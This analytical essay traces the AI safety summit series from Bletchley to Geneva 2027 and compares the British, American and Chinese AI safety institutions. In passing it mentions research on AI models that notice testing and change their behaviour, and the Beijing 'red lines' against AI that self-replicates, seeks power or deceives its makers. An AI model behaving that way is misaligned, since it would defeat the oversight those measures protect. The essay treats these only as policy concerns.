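Martin approved of the summit but had doubts about its subject. He saw three camps there. Some people feared extinction, others (including Meta's representatives) were optimists, and a middle group, which included him, saw a series of separate and manageable security problems. He warned that governments had made a similar mistake ten or twenty years earlier, when they prepared in good faith for a "Cyber Pearl Harbor" that never came and paid less attention to the ordinary software flaws that let criminals and hostile states steal data on an industrial scale. Gill, in *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit is a bold gamble*, noted similar complaints in the week before the summit about its "doom-laden focus".

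The organizers replied that they did not mean to minimize present harms, which other forums were already handling, and that the summit should complement that work without duplicating it. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) adds that work on one kind of risk does not exclude work on the other. That is true of research in general but less true of a summit, where a prime minister's time is scarce. Critics did get some of what they wanted. In TIME's *U.K.'s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress* (2023), Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group, said the scope seemed to have widened late in the process to include nearer dangers, which she welcomed.

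Kak's main complaint was about "a complete industry capture of this conversation", and she feared rules that would protect the largest firms from competition. The hosts thought they could not test the companies' models without the companies' cooperation, and this limited them. According to TIME, officials had asked for the inner workings of the models earlier that year, been refused, and decided that keeping the companies friendly mattered more than pressing the request. On the eve of the summit, Donelan told a reception at Google DeepMind that the biggest risk was missing out on what AI could offer. Sunak has since gone further, telling Olson (2025), in *ChatGPT Has Been Handed the Right to Self-Rule*, that "the right thing to do here is not to regulate" because the companies were cooperating with government testers voluntarily. The summit put little pressure on the companies, though this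 doesn't prove that they wrote the agenda.

Outsiders had even less influence. Scholars of field-configuring events use the term *interactional openness* for how much an event lets people who do not usually meet talk to each other, including outsiders and decision-makers. Bletchley was open in the sense that it brought together Chinese officials, American executives and safety researchers. Clifford thought it created relationships that would not otherwise have existed. But Vidushi Marda, who lives in Bangalore and attended for the nonprofit REAL ML, asked why most of the civil society delegates were American or British. "Most of the consequential decisions are pretty opaque to us," she said.

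The government could point to four preparatory events with bodies such as the Royal Society and to online question sessions. It also told the UK Parliament that it had consulted hundreds of British stakeholders. According to Quartz, James Cleverly, the foreign secretary, defended the range of countries by saying: "If it was just Euro-Atlantic and China, we would miss stuff." These replies answer the charge of secrecy better than the charge of powerlessness. At Lausanne in 1999, governments overturned the hosts' plan because the conference still had to agree on it. At Bletchley, by contrast, the declaration was ready for publication on November 1, the day guests arrived.

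### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and Britain organized the second summit together six months later. It was more modest, and most countries sent ministers instead of leaders. Brookings' *The Bletchley Park process could be a building block for global cooperation* (2024) describes how innovation and inclusivity joined safety as official themes, though the governments wrote little about what they would do on either. They were more specific about safety. In the Seoul Declaration, they agreed to create or expand safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. In a separate Statement of Intent, ten countries and the European Union committed to linking these institutes in a network. Sixteen companies also promised to publish safety frameworks.

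China had signed the declaration at Bletchley. It attended the Seoul summit but did not sign the declaration there. Nor did it join the Statement of Intent, which was signed by the same countries that had met without China on the second day at Bletchley. The Chinese company Zhipu did sign the companies' commitments. Brookings thinks China may have been trying out cooperation through a company while its government avoided a process it saw as Western, but says the reason is unclear.

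Clifford had offered another explanation in advance. He thought China had reason to talk in late 2023 because it felt far behind in AI. By the time of his interview, Chinese developers were recovering their confidence, and he doubted that the hosts could have secured even the thin Bletchley text if they had met in May. If he was right, delaying the first summit to prepare better might have produced a weaker agreement.

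### How much the summits could decide

By Lampel and Meyer's standard, both summits had a weak mandate to set rules. No government had agreed in advance to be bound by the result, and even the United States, Britain's closest ally, competed for attention. It announced its own safety institute during the Bletchley summit, and Harris gave her main speech elsewhere to get more press coverage, according to BNN Bloomberg (2023).

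The summits had a stronger mandate to set the terms of discussion because they had almost no rivals. Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) calls Bletchley the first high-level international political process to focus on advanced AI and its safety. The G7 had published a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, but neither the G7 nor the OECD focused mainly on the most capable models. The summits were the only place where governments could discuss those models with the companies that made them present.

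The summits also worked as deadlines, to a limited extent. In the week before Bletchley, the British government published a paper on the risks of frontier AI and announced its safety institute, and seven leading companies published their safety policies. President Biden signed an executive order on AI two days before the summit opened. Martin suggests that Britain's summit may have acted as "a forcing function" on the United States, but Biden's government had already been negotiating with AI companies for months and might well have issued the order anyway.

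Bletchley lacked what scholars call *temporal boundedness*, because it was not a real deadline after which the chance to decide would be gone. The chair's summary includes eight ideas that were more ambitious, which participants discussed but put off, such as making voluntary promises legally binding, treating powerful models as dangerous until someone proves them safe, and letting governments test models early in training. Nobody lost anything by waiting, since there would be another summit in six months. Martin thought the event "more a conference than a summit", which fits a meeting where participants could discuss these ideas without having to decide on them.

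Velasco and colleagues, who wrote for the Oxford Martin School just before the third summit, think this looseness helped. With no permanent secretariat or membership rules, each host could shape the program and had a strong reason to make the summit succeed. The involvement of heads of government gave negotiators leverage, and regular meetings led to commitments with deadlines. At Seoul, for example, companies agreed to present their safety frameworks by the Paris summit. Velasco and colleagues also credit the summits with strengthening the safety teams inside AI companies.

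*The AI Summit Series*, Velasco's separate analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), puts more weight on who took part. She argues that companies could not have made a joint commitment at the G7 or G20 because those are meetings of states. She also thinks the summits benefited from their close ties to the safety institutes, which could supply expertise and continue the work between meetings.

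The memo was written by people sympathetic to the summits. Henry de Zoete, one of its lead authors, had led Britain's work on the Bletchley summit and was one of the country's chief negotiators for Seoul, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete*. Bengio was a co-author. Their explanation is persuasive but incomplete. The memo acknowledges that the freedom they praise had a drawback, since a host who can shape the program can also change its subject, as France was about to do in Paris.

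### The International AI Safety Report

The summits' most lasting scientific product has depended less on the host's interests. It began as a British proposal, circulated with the October draft, for a panel of academics to write a yearly "state of the science" report on AI safety. The panel would summarize existing research and do none of its own. Every country at Bletchley, including China, welcomed the plan.

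The British government asked Yoshua Bengio to chair the writing of the report. He had won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honor, for his part in developing deep learning, and sat on a scientific advisory board of the United Nations. He had also signed the statement on extinction earlier that year, so he had already taken a side on the question that most divided his colleagues. The way the work was organized partly made up for this. Academics write the text, and a panel of representatives from the participating countries advises them. Brookings compares the arrangement to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, but governments approve that panel's summaries line by line, whereas Bengio's writers make the final decisions on theirs.

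An interim version of the International AI Safety Report came out days before the Seoul summit. According to Britain's safety institute, UK AISI, it involved representatives from 30 countries, the European Union and the United Nations. The first full edition followed on January 29, 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology adopted International Artificial Intelligence safety report*, 2025). Nearly a hundred experts contributed to this edition, which covers the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI.

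The International AI Safety Report describes disagreements among experts. On loss of control, the 2025 edition explains that some experts find it implausible, some think it likely, and others consider it fairly unlikely but severe enough to deserve attention. It does not include a vote or an average. This can frustrate officials who want to know whom to believe, but it gives skeptics no reason to withdraw. The report also covers loss of control, a worry that AI researchers once preferred to dismiss, alongside fraud and cyberattacks.

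Brookings had pointed out that the climate model has a weakness when applied to AI, which changes faster than the climate. A yearly survey of AI can be out of date by the time officials read it, so Bengio's team published two shorter updates in the autumn of 2025. A second full edition followed in February 2026, shortly before the summit in India. Like the first, it describes the evidence and possible safeguards without recommending policies, which is probably one reason governments that disagree about regulation have kept supporting the report.

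## Why did the later summits turn away from safety?

Governments held climate conferences for almost thirty years before they held a summit on AI safety, and scholars of field-configuring events have studied why the climate conferences lost momentum. At the third conference, in Kyoto in 1997, industrialized countries accepted legally binding limits on their emissions. At the seventeenth, in Durban in 2011, governments negotiated for an unusually long time, and the main result was a decision to postpone the next treaty until 2015.

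The AI summits changed much faster. The first, in November 2023, was about the dangers of the most capable models. The fourth, in February 2026, ended with a declaration that does not contain the word "safety". One possible reason, suggested by the climate research, is that the summits took on too many people and subjects. Another is that new governments and hosts wanted different things from them.

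### How a series of meetings stalls

Schüßler, Rüling and Wittneben (2013), in *Moving Deckchairs Around the Titanic?*, asked when and why conferences fail to bring about change, because earlier research had mostly looked at successful ones. They interviewed 28 people at two climate meetings in 2008 and 2009, held 11 follow-up interviews with experts, and observed 13 major events. They also sorted by theme the contents of 204 issues of a bulletin that reported on the annual conferences from 1995 to 2011.

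Researchers compared UN climate conferences by how far each worked as a real deadline (temporal boundedness) and how freely people mixed there (interactional openness). In ordinary years, little was at stake and people mixed easily. One observer at the 2008 conference in Poznań welcomed its low importance because "everyone is more relaxed, and there is more openness for our issues". At the high-stakes conferences in Kyoto, Bali and Copenhagen, participants felt the deadline more strongly, but negotiators had less contact with everyone else.

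The 2009 Copenhagen conference failed on both counts. Technical talks beforehand had not brought the countries' positions together, so the organizers tried to create pressure in other ways. The Danish hosts called the conference a summit. UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon asked the advertising industry to help publicize it, and the UN added a second layer of preparatory meetings for political leaders. As a result, the political and technical negotiations diverged before the conference opened. Rumors spread of a parallel, informal process, and so many people came that the logistics broke down.

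The climate conferences had also been growing for years. After the Kyoto Protocol took effect in 2005, more kinds of participants came and brought more issues, until no one could follow the whole agenda. Most participants still found the trip worthwhile. Schüßler (2011) describes the conferences as a fixed point around which scattered organizations planned their activities. According to Schüßler and colleagues, the participants' interest in keeping the process alive turned the conferences into field maintenance, with much activity and little change. *On melting summits* (2014), the published version of the study, adds that much of this activity had no connection to the institutions at the center of climate policy. The people who most wanted change looked for other venues, such as the World People's Conference on Climate Change.

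This is a single, extreme case, since slowing climate change requires millions of organizations and people to change how they produce and consume. The study also ended before the 2015 conference, which produced the Paris Agreement. A series of meetings can evidently recover from a long stall, as long as governments keep holding them.

### Paris, February 2025

France hosted the third AI summit with India as co-chair and named it the AI Action Summit. More than 1,000 people from over 100 countries attended, compared with about 100 people at Bletchley Park. According to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, the larger size made agreement harder but helped France attract investors. President Emmanuel Macron presented AI as an opportunity and used the phrase "plug baby, plug!" to advertise France's nuclear electricity to companies seeking power for data centers. France announced investment commitments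 of more than €109 billion.

The French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025) lists five themes: AI for public services, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Safety, which had been the whole subject of the summit fifteen months earlier, now fell mostly under "trust".

Fifty-eight countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission signed the final statement of the AI Action Summit (2025). In it, they commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits for their role in "progressing international cooperation on AI safety" and note the voluntary commitments that companies and governments made there. They then promise further work on false information and transparency, but do not mention loss of control, misuse or frontier models. The passage reads as if safety were mainly the work of the earlier summits.

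The United States and Britain refused to sign the summit's statement. According to The Spectator's *JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU*, Vance, who had been US vice president for three weeks, told the other leaders that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI. Adamson and Madhani (2025) report that he also warned against "excessive regulation", a rebuke to the Europeans. The Law Gazette noted that the United States declined to give reasons for not signing, but CSIS heard that the US delegation disliked the statement's emphasis on multilateral cooperation and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment.

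Britain complained that the statement was too weak. According to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, a government spokesperson said it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal properly with harder questions about national security. Five months later, a minister gave the House of Lords the same reasons (Twycross, 2025). Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, found it hard to see which part of the text the government disagreed with. The trade body UKAI welcomed the refusal to sign, partly because it kept open the chance to work closely with American partners. But the prime minister's office denied following the United States.

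Britain was right that the statement was vague. But a year later it endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which is no firmer on either point, and this time the United States did too. The official reasons are therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

### New Delhi, February 2026

India called the fourth summit the AI Impact Summit and organized it around "people, planet and progress", with seven working groups. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj et al., 2026) puts attendance at about 600,000, including 22 heads of state or government. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), whose contributors attended, puts attendance at half that and describes the event as "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference". Companies announced more than $200 billion of investment, including $110 billion over seven years from Reliance Industries.

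Singh and colleagues counted 15 references to AI safety in the Bletchley declaration, 14 in Seoul's, 6 in Paris's and none in New Delhi's. The count is crude, because negotiators can discuss a subject under another name, and the New Delhi text does call for "secure, trustworthy and robust AI". However, one of the New Delhi working groups was called "Safe and Trusted AI", and it proposed an "AI Safety Commons", a shared collection of tools for testing AI systems. The declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) changes the heading to "Secure and Trusted AI" and lists a "Trusted AI Commons". The two collections appear to be the same project, so somebody probably removed "safety" on purpose.

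When India released the declaration, 86 countries and two international organizations had endorsed it, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reports that three more countries joined within days. Singh and colleagues later counted 92 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. China, Russia, Britain and the United States all endorsed it.

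The United States endorsed the New Delhi declaration even though Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said at the same summit that his government totally rejected "global governance of AI". Brookings suggests that the Trump administration may accept cooperation as long as nothing is binding. The declaration supports this reading, since it uses the word "voluntary" ten times. It also avoids most of the language that reportedly bothered the Americans in Paris. The Paris statement was about "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the New Delhi declaration doesn't use either adjective or the word "diversity". India got the longest list of signers in the series with a text that almost no one had reason to object to.

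Thirteen developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and India's Sarvam AI, voluntarily committed to publish anonymized data on how people use their systems and to test those systems better in languages and cultures that developers tend to neglect. Fortune (2026) put these under the heading "A pair of safety commitments", but that label fits the testing better than the usage data. Testing in more languages can reveal failures that English tests miss, while the usage data is meant to help governments understand what AI does to jobs, skills and productivity, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*. In Seoul, by contrast, companies had promised to publish frameworks for handling dangerous capabilities.

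### The United Nations opens its own forum

Five months after the New Delhi summit, the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, on July 6 and 7, 2026. Governments had promised it in the 2024 Global Digital Compact, and the General Assembly then created it by resolution. Diplomats from El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired it (UN, 2026). CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026) reports more than 3,000 participants, including over 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries.

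The UN's new scientific panel on AI presented its annual report straight after the opening ceremony, according to the program in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026). UN Ukraine's *New Global Dialogue Urges to Shape AI Around People, Rights, and Trust* (2026) reports that Secretary-General António Guterres warned in the opening session that an experiment was under way on human societies "without a plan, and without consent".

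Digital Watch's *UN invites leaders for AI governance dialogue* lists safe AI among the four themes for discussion, but safety did not dominate the event. The co-chairs' summary, published by the UN, describes four areas in which views were converging. The first is that AI holds promise for development if countries weigh its opportunities against its risks, and the second is that countries remain unequal in computing power, data and skills. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, nevertheless call the event a rare opportunity as other avenues for international cooperation shrink.

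| Event | Attendance | Agenda | Signers | Safety outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park, 2023 | About 100 | Misuse and loss of control of frontier AI | 28 countries and the EU | Declaration on catastrophic risk; plan for a scientific report |
| AI Action Summit, Paris, 2025 | More than 1,000 | Public services, work, innovation and culture, trust, governance | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | No new commitments on frontier AI in the statement |
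| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi, 2026 | 300,000 to 600,000 | People, planet and progress | 92 countries, the EU and a UN agency | Voluntary collection of testing tools |
| UN Global Dialogue, Geneva, 2026 | More than 3,000 | Four themes, one of them safe AI | None; the co-chairs wrote a summary | Discussion of safe AI |

### Did the summits grow too big, or did politics change them?

From Paris onwards, the AI summits followed much of the pattern of climate summits. They grew in participants, subjects and signers, while their declarations asked little of the governments that signed. Governments agreed on future hosts more easily than on policy. Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026) predicted that the New Delhi summit would probably not produce a meaningful agreement on governance because it was "too crowded a platform, with too many agendas". It recommended working out solutions in smaller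 settings, then using the large gatherings to spread them. After Paris, some European officials told CSIS they were considering asking for an end to the summits.

The comparison with climate conferences doesn't fit the timing, because those conferences took more than a decade to slow down, while the AI summits had changed direction by their third meeting. The climate conferences also kept their subject. Delegates in Durban put off a decision about emissions, but they still met to discuss emissions. Leaders at the AI summits in Paris and New Delhi moved on to other subjects more than they postponed decisions about dangerous AI.

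The size of the AI summits was also partly a political choice. The climate talks grew largely because many people wanted to influence a process with legal force, whereas the host of each AI summit could decide how many people to invite and what they should discuss. Britain had capped attendance to keep the discussion focused. France could have done the same, but it wanted a large event because that suited its industrial aims.

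Donald Trump's election explains the missing American signature on the Paris summit's final statement better than it explains the agenda. According to the French Foreign Ministry, more than 800 people had been meeting regularly in preparatory groups since the summer of 2024, before Trump won that November, so US policy under him cannot explain why France chose a broader summit. Vance's speech also came too late to matter much, since Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* reports that the final statement was identical to a draft the publication had leaked the week before.

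Britain, which had started the summits on safety, also changed government in July 2024. The new prime minister had no personal stake in the summits, and no other major government took over Britain's role. It is hard to say how much a more committed British government could have done, because France controlled the program.

US policy probably mattered more in New Delhi. India wanted as many signatures as possible, including the American one, which France had failed to get, and negotiators could see from the Paris summit which words might keep the US from signing. This would explain why the word "safety" disappeared from the declaration even though the working group had kept it. But nobody has published an account of the negotiations, and India had its own reasons to prefer other subjects. It wanted data centers and a summit about using AI rather than about the few companies that build the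 most capable models. CEPA, a Washington think tank, describes the summits as now "organized around growth and competition".

The UN Dialogue offers a rough check on these explanations because it had no single host government with an industry to promote, and almost every country took part. Safety was still only one of its four themes, and inequality between countries took up much of the discussion. Inviting everyone therefore seems to be enough to push safety down an agenda, as the climate research suggests, but not enough to remove the word altogether. The politics of New Delhi may help explain why the word was removed there.

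ChatGPT did much to make AI safety a subject for heads of government, but the later summits turned away from safety for political and organizational reasons. Models became much more capable between Bletchley and New Delhi, so governments responding only to the technology would have spent more time on its dangers.

### Was it a loss?

Many safety researchers criticized the Paris summit. Stuart Russell told Transformer that the summit statement's failure to address catastrophic risks was "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude". According to CSIS, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the summit a "missed opportunity" and the Future of Life Institute urged countries not to sign the statement. CSIS also found that many of the companies that had promised in Seoul to write safety frameworks had done so, but none presented one at the summit, where they showed new products instead.

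Three Oxford ethicists, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, welcomed the shift away from AI safety in *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, though they were disappointed with the summit as a whole. The 28 countries at Bletchley had no special right to decide what the rest of the world should worry about, and the case for broadening the agenda is strongest for countries that will mostly buy AI rather than build it. A health ministry in such a country may need to know whether a diagnostic system works in the local language and who will pay for the computers. Brookings attributes the new agenda partly to a fear of being excluded by cost, regulation or systems that do not suit local needs. Singh and colleagues argue that New Delhi established development as a legitimate aim of international cooperation on AI, rather than a secondary matter to take up after safety.

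Both sides have a point, but the objection to Paris and New Delhi is stronger than it may look. Other international bodies already worked on development and access to technology, but no other regular meeting brought heads of government together with frontier developers to discuss loss of control. The British hosts had used similar reasoning when they left bias and job losses to existing forums. The later summits could also have broadened their agenda without dropping safety. An AI system that helps someone start an epidemic would be at least as dangerous for a country with few hospitals as for a richer one, and the poorer country would be less able to test the system itself.

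Singh and colleagues propose an international institution, modeled on the physics laboratory CERN, that would independently audit AI models. Testing is expensive, and large companies and a few governments do most of it. A shared institution could satisfy both sides by giving developing countries access to safety work as well as to AI.

Ministers at Bletchley may have been reassured that other governments shared their worry about loss of control. In Paris, they heard the American vice president mock talk of safety in front of dozens of leaders, and even those whose own opinions had not changed may have concluded that raising the subject had become awkward. This, too, is a guess.

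### Safety moves to the side events

People concerned about safety kept attending the summits. About 100 side events took place around the Paris summit over about ten days, and several dealt with frontier AI and loss of human control. IASEAI, a safety and ethics association, held its first conference in the city that week. CSIS wrote that Yoshua Bengio, whose International AI Safety Report had just come out, seemed to be everywhere at the side events. It also wrote that companies were looking for business while everyone else seemed to be having "an entirely separate, although very lively, summit".

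*What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) describes side events in New Delhi as increasingly formal meeting places for people who work on AI ethics and safety, such as AI Safety Connect, the Global South AI Research Colloquium and the Participatory AI Research and Practice Symposium. Some safety work remained inside the summit. Bengio presented the second edition of his report, and panels discussed how to test models that had already mastered existing tests.

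This resembles what Schüßler saw in climate policy, where the people most in need of change looked for other forums. But the safety groups still met in the same city and the same week as the summit, because it brought together officials, company staff and journalists. A researcher could still meet a civil servant over lunch and follow up a month later. In this way, the side events gave the field some of what Asilomar and Puerto Rico had given it, on a larger scale and more often.

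The side events had very little authority, however. Nobody at AI Safety Connect could commit a government to anything, and a minister could attend the whole official program without hearing about loss of control. The meetings helped sustain the safety field while the summit dealt with other business. *On melting summits* found the same weakness in climate conferences, where participants did much that was useful to them without affecting the negotiations.

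### Geneva, June 2027

The next summit will show whether a new host, Switzerland, can bring safety back to the agenda. It will take place on June 21 and 22, 2027, at Palexpo, the conference center that hosted the UN Dialogue. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) gives the theme as "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The two priorities are AI as a source of prosperity for all and its "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". The word "safe" has returned, but it describes how people use AI rather than what developers build, and "safe use" could cover anything from loss of control to a badly designed chatbot.

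Some of the preparations suggest a more serious event. The Swiss government chose Fabiola Gianotti, a former director-general of CERN, to lead the work. It expects the main event to cost about 6 million Swiss francs and says sponsors will have no influence over the agenda or the political results. *Shaping Switzerland's AI Summit Strategy* (2026), by GenAI Zürich and ICT4Peace, describes a roundtable for researchers, companies and civil society that Swiss diplomats helped run well before the government settled on a theme. Gianotti's appointment may also help the proposal for a CERN-like testing body, although the government has not said it supports one.

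*Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), from the Swiss communications office BAKOM, describes a series of preparatory events called "Road to Geneva", which will be open to governments, businesses, researchers and civil society. Organizers can announce their own events on the summit's website. If the hosts use the results, this could connect the side meetings to the official program more closely than in Paris or New Delhi. It could also add more subjects to an already crowded agenda.

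The Swiss government has deliberately left its plan open so that it can respond to new developments in AI, and safety may get more attention if the technology alarms leaders before June. But Switzerland, like Britain, France and India before it, can choose the theme for only one summit. Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026) reports that the United Arab Emirates will host the summit in 2028, and it can choose a different theme.

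## How did acceptance differ between countries?

The bodies that governments set up around the summits are better evidence of how far a country accepts AI safety than the declarations it signed, because an organization with staff and a budget is harder to redirect than a summit.

Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes about a week apart in autumn 2023. By late 2026, the British institute was warning the prime minister about AI systems that improve themselves, while the American one had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research. China held very large official AI conferences but had no government agency quite like either institute.

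### Britain keeps its institute

Britain's AI Safety Institute grew out of a taskforce that existed before the summit that made the institute famous. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) traces it to the Foundation Model Taskforce, which the government announced in April 2023 with £100 million. The government renamed this the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November.

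The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), reprinted from The New York Times, instead gives the origin as Sunak's Downing Street meeting with Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, but the government had announced the taskforce a month earlier. The meeting may have changed the taskforce's purpose. The April announcement was about helping Britain "build and adopt" safe AI, which sounds more like industrial policy than a search for dangerous capabilities.

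By May 2026 UK AISI had roughly 100 employees from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. It reports funding of £66 million per financial year, and in October 2026 HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million. Staff other than senior leaders earn at most £145,000 a year, and The Star reports that many gave up pay packages worth millions of dollars at AI companies. Ian Hogarth, who chairs the institute, sold his early stake in Anthropic to avoid a conflict of interest. These sacrifices are better evidence of the institute's standing than signatures on a letter, because people who sign a letter give up very little.

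The institute also supports researchers elsewhere. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* describes a £5 million program with grants of up to £200,000 per project. That maximum is somewhat more than many of the three-year projects received in total from Musk's program in 2015, and this time the money came from a government.

In February 2025, soon after the Paris summit, UK ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. According to ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established*, they also announced a team on criminal misuse and closer work with the national security services. In 2026 the institute's researchers were still studying an older question, whether AI models notice that someone is testing them and change their behavior. This question matters mainly to people who worry about deception and loss of control.

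The institute has survived under three prime ministers from two parties and has had unusually direct access to them. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, has also served as the prime minister's adviser on AI. Henry de Zoete, who led Britain's work on the Bletchley summit, now directs the institute with Nate Burnikell. In late November 2026 the two directors sent the current prime minister a warning, published as *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

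Burnham read part of it aloud to a parliamentary committee the next day. The directors write that companies are using AI to build their next models and that this seems to be speeding up development, according to the transcript published by the MP Liam Byrne, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). They say it is highly uncertain whether AI could eventually build better AI without human involvement. *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), in The Straits Times, reports that the institute also said existing safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems.

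*We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) reports that Burnham will chair a new cabinet committee on AI. He also wants the G20, which Britain will lead in 2027, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. In 2022 the government was still setting "hypothetical" risks aside. AI has changed enormously since then, so even a prime minister without an institute might well have become worried. But Burnham could quote his own officials, whereas Sunak in 2023 had to rely largely on company heads and a public statement.

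The institute still has no regulatory power, and a British minister who hears about a danger early may have no legal means of making a company deal with it. The Star adds that companies do not tell the institute how they train their best models, and that the institute shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies.

### The American institute loses its protectors

The US institute began with the same purpose but much less money. Araujo and colleagues put its funding at $10 million and its staff at around a dozen in 2024. Mitchell's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department created the institute at President Biden's direction. This left it vulnerable when Trump took office in January 2025. The next month, Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025) reported that the new administration was targeting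 the institute in its mass firings of recently hired staff. Nobody from the institute had been invited to the Paris summit.

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) describes the renamed center in its title as "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", but he kept the center and asked it to make sure commercial AI systems stayed secure.

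Competition with China gave the center a new justification. In a June 2026 letter released by Senator Budd's office (2026), the center's supporters praise it for showing publicly how Chinese models compare with American ones and for publishing research on their security flaws. This is close to what Suchman called pragmatic legitimacy, because a senator with no interest in loss of control can still want a government laboratory that finds faults in Chinese models.

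That support did not protect the center within the administration. That month, Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reported, citing unnamed sources in The Wall Street Journal, that officials had told the center to pause its public reports on models. An executive order of June 2 set up a voluntary scheme to give the government early access to new models. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), the order put the Treasury and two security agencies in charge and gave the center's parent body only a consulting role.

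The center also kept losing directors. The administration hired one in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the head of the parent body took over as acting director (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). In November, the post was still vacant and the reports had not resumed, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story. Two former officials told the AP that the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics feared this would let politicians alter or bury the findings, while others thought being closer to the president might bring more attention and money.

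By then the center had another name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. As Terrill (2026) explains in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, the federal government has adopted "super intelligence" as its term for AI, although some experts find it more aspirational than accurate. The center's new name therefore does not mean that the government has accepted Bostrom's view. Because the government uses the term for any AI system, the term is now almost useless for discussing machines smarter than people.

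Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports, citing two sources, that the center continues to test new models. The center's technical staff, who include the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, are widely thought to be among the strongest in Washington. But neither the companies nor the rest of the government have to listen to the center. Its annual allocation is still $10 million, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. IFP, a Washington think tank, puts the operating budget at $15 million and estimates that the center would need at least $84 million a year to do everything assigned to it in the administration's AI plan.

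Congress has been friendlier. In June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously to establish the center in law, which would make it harder for a president to close. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would allow $20 million a year. The bill's Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, said that was too little and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure.

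The Commerce Department's AI testing center struggles to keep a director, but its weakness is little evidence of how American researchers view AI safety. Most of the conferences, foundations and companies that made AI safety a field are in the United States, and they do not depend on the department. The British government has become one of the field's main employers, but students in the United States can have good careers in AI safety without a strong government center.

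### China and the word *anquan*

Chinese has one ordinary word, *anquan*, for both "safety" and "security". An official text about the *anquan* of AI can therefore cover stolen data, cyberattacks, politically forbidden content and loss of human control. The AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee published in September 2024, discusses biased data and leaks of personal information, and also mentions that AI might one day escape human control. Counting how often the word appears, as Singh and colleagues did with the summit declarations, would reveal very little about Chinese policy because the count wouldn't show which danger each passage is about.

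Chinese scientists were visibly interested in the narrower subject before Bletchley. In June 2023 the Beijing Academy of AI, a research institute, held a separate forum on safety and alignment at its annual conference, where Altman and Hinton both spoke. That October, senior scientists from China and the West met at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, for the first International Dialogue on AI Safety. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University convened the meeting. Further dialogues took place in Beijing and Venice in 2024 and in Shanghai in July 2025.

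Like the early meetings in Puerto Rico and at Asilomar, these dialogues are small and private, and participants try to leave with a statement they can all sign. In Beijing in March 2024, they agreed on several "red lines": no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, help people make weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own, or deceive its makers. Yao also signed the 2025 appeal to the United Nations, which called for "red lines" eighteen months later.

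The dialogues probably mattered most because they affected what each side believed about the other. People in Washington and London often argue that caution is pointless because China would not slow down. A statement from eminent Chinese scientists weakens that argument a little but does not refute it, because the scientists cannot commit their government. Chinese officials are likely to listen to Yao, a Turing Award winner, but outsiders have no good way to tell what they do with his advice.

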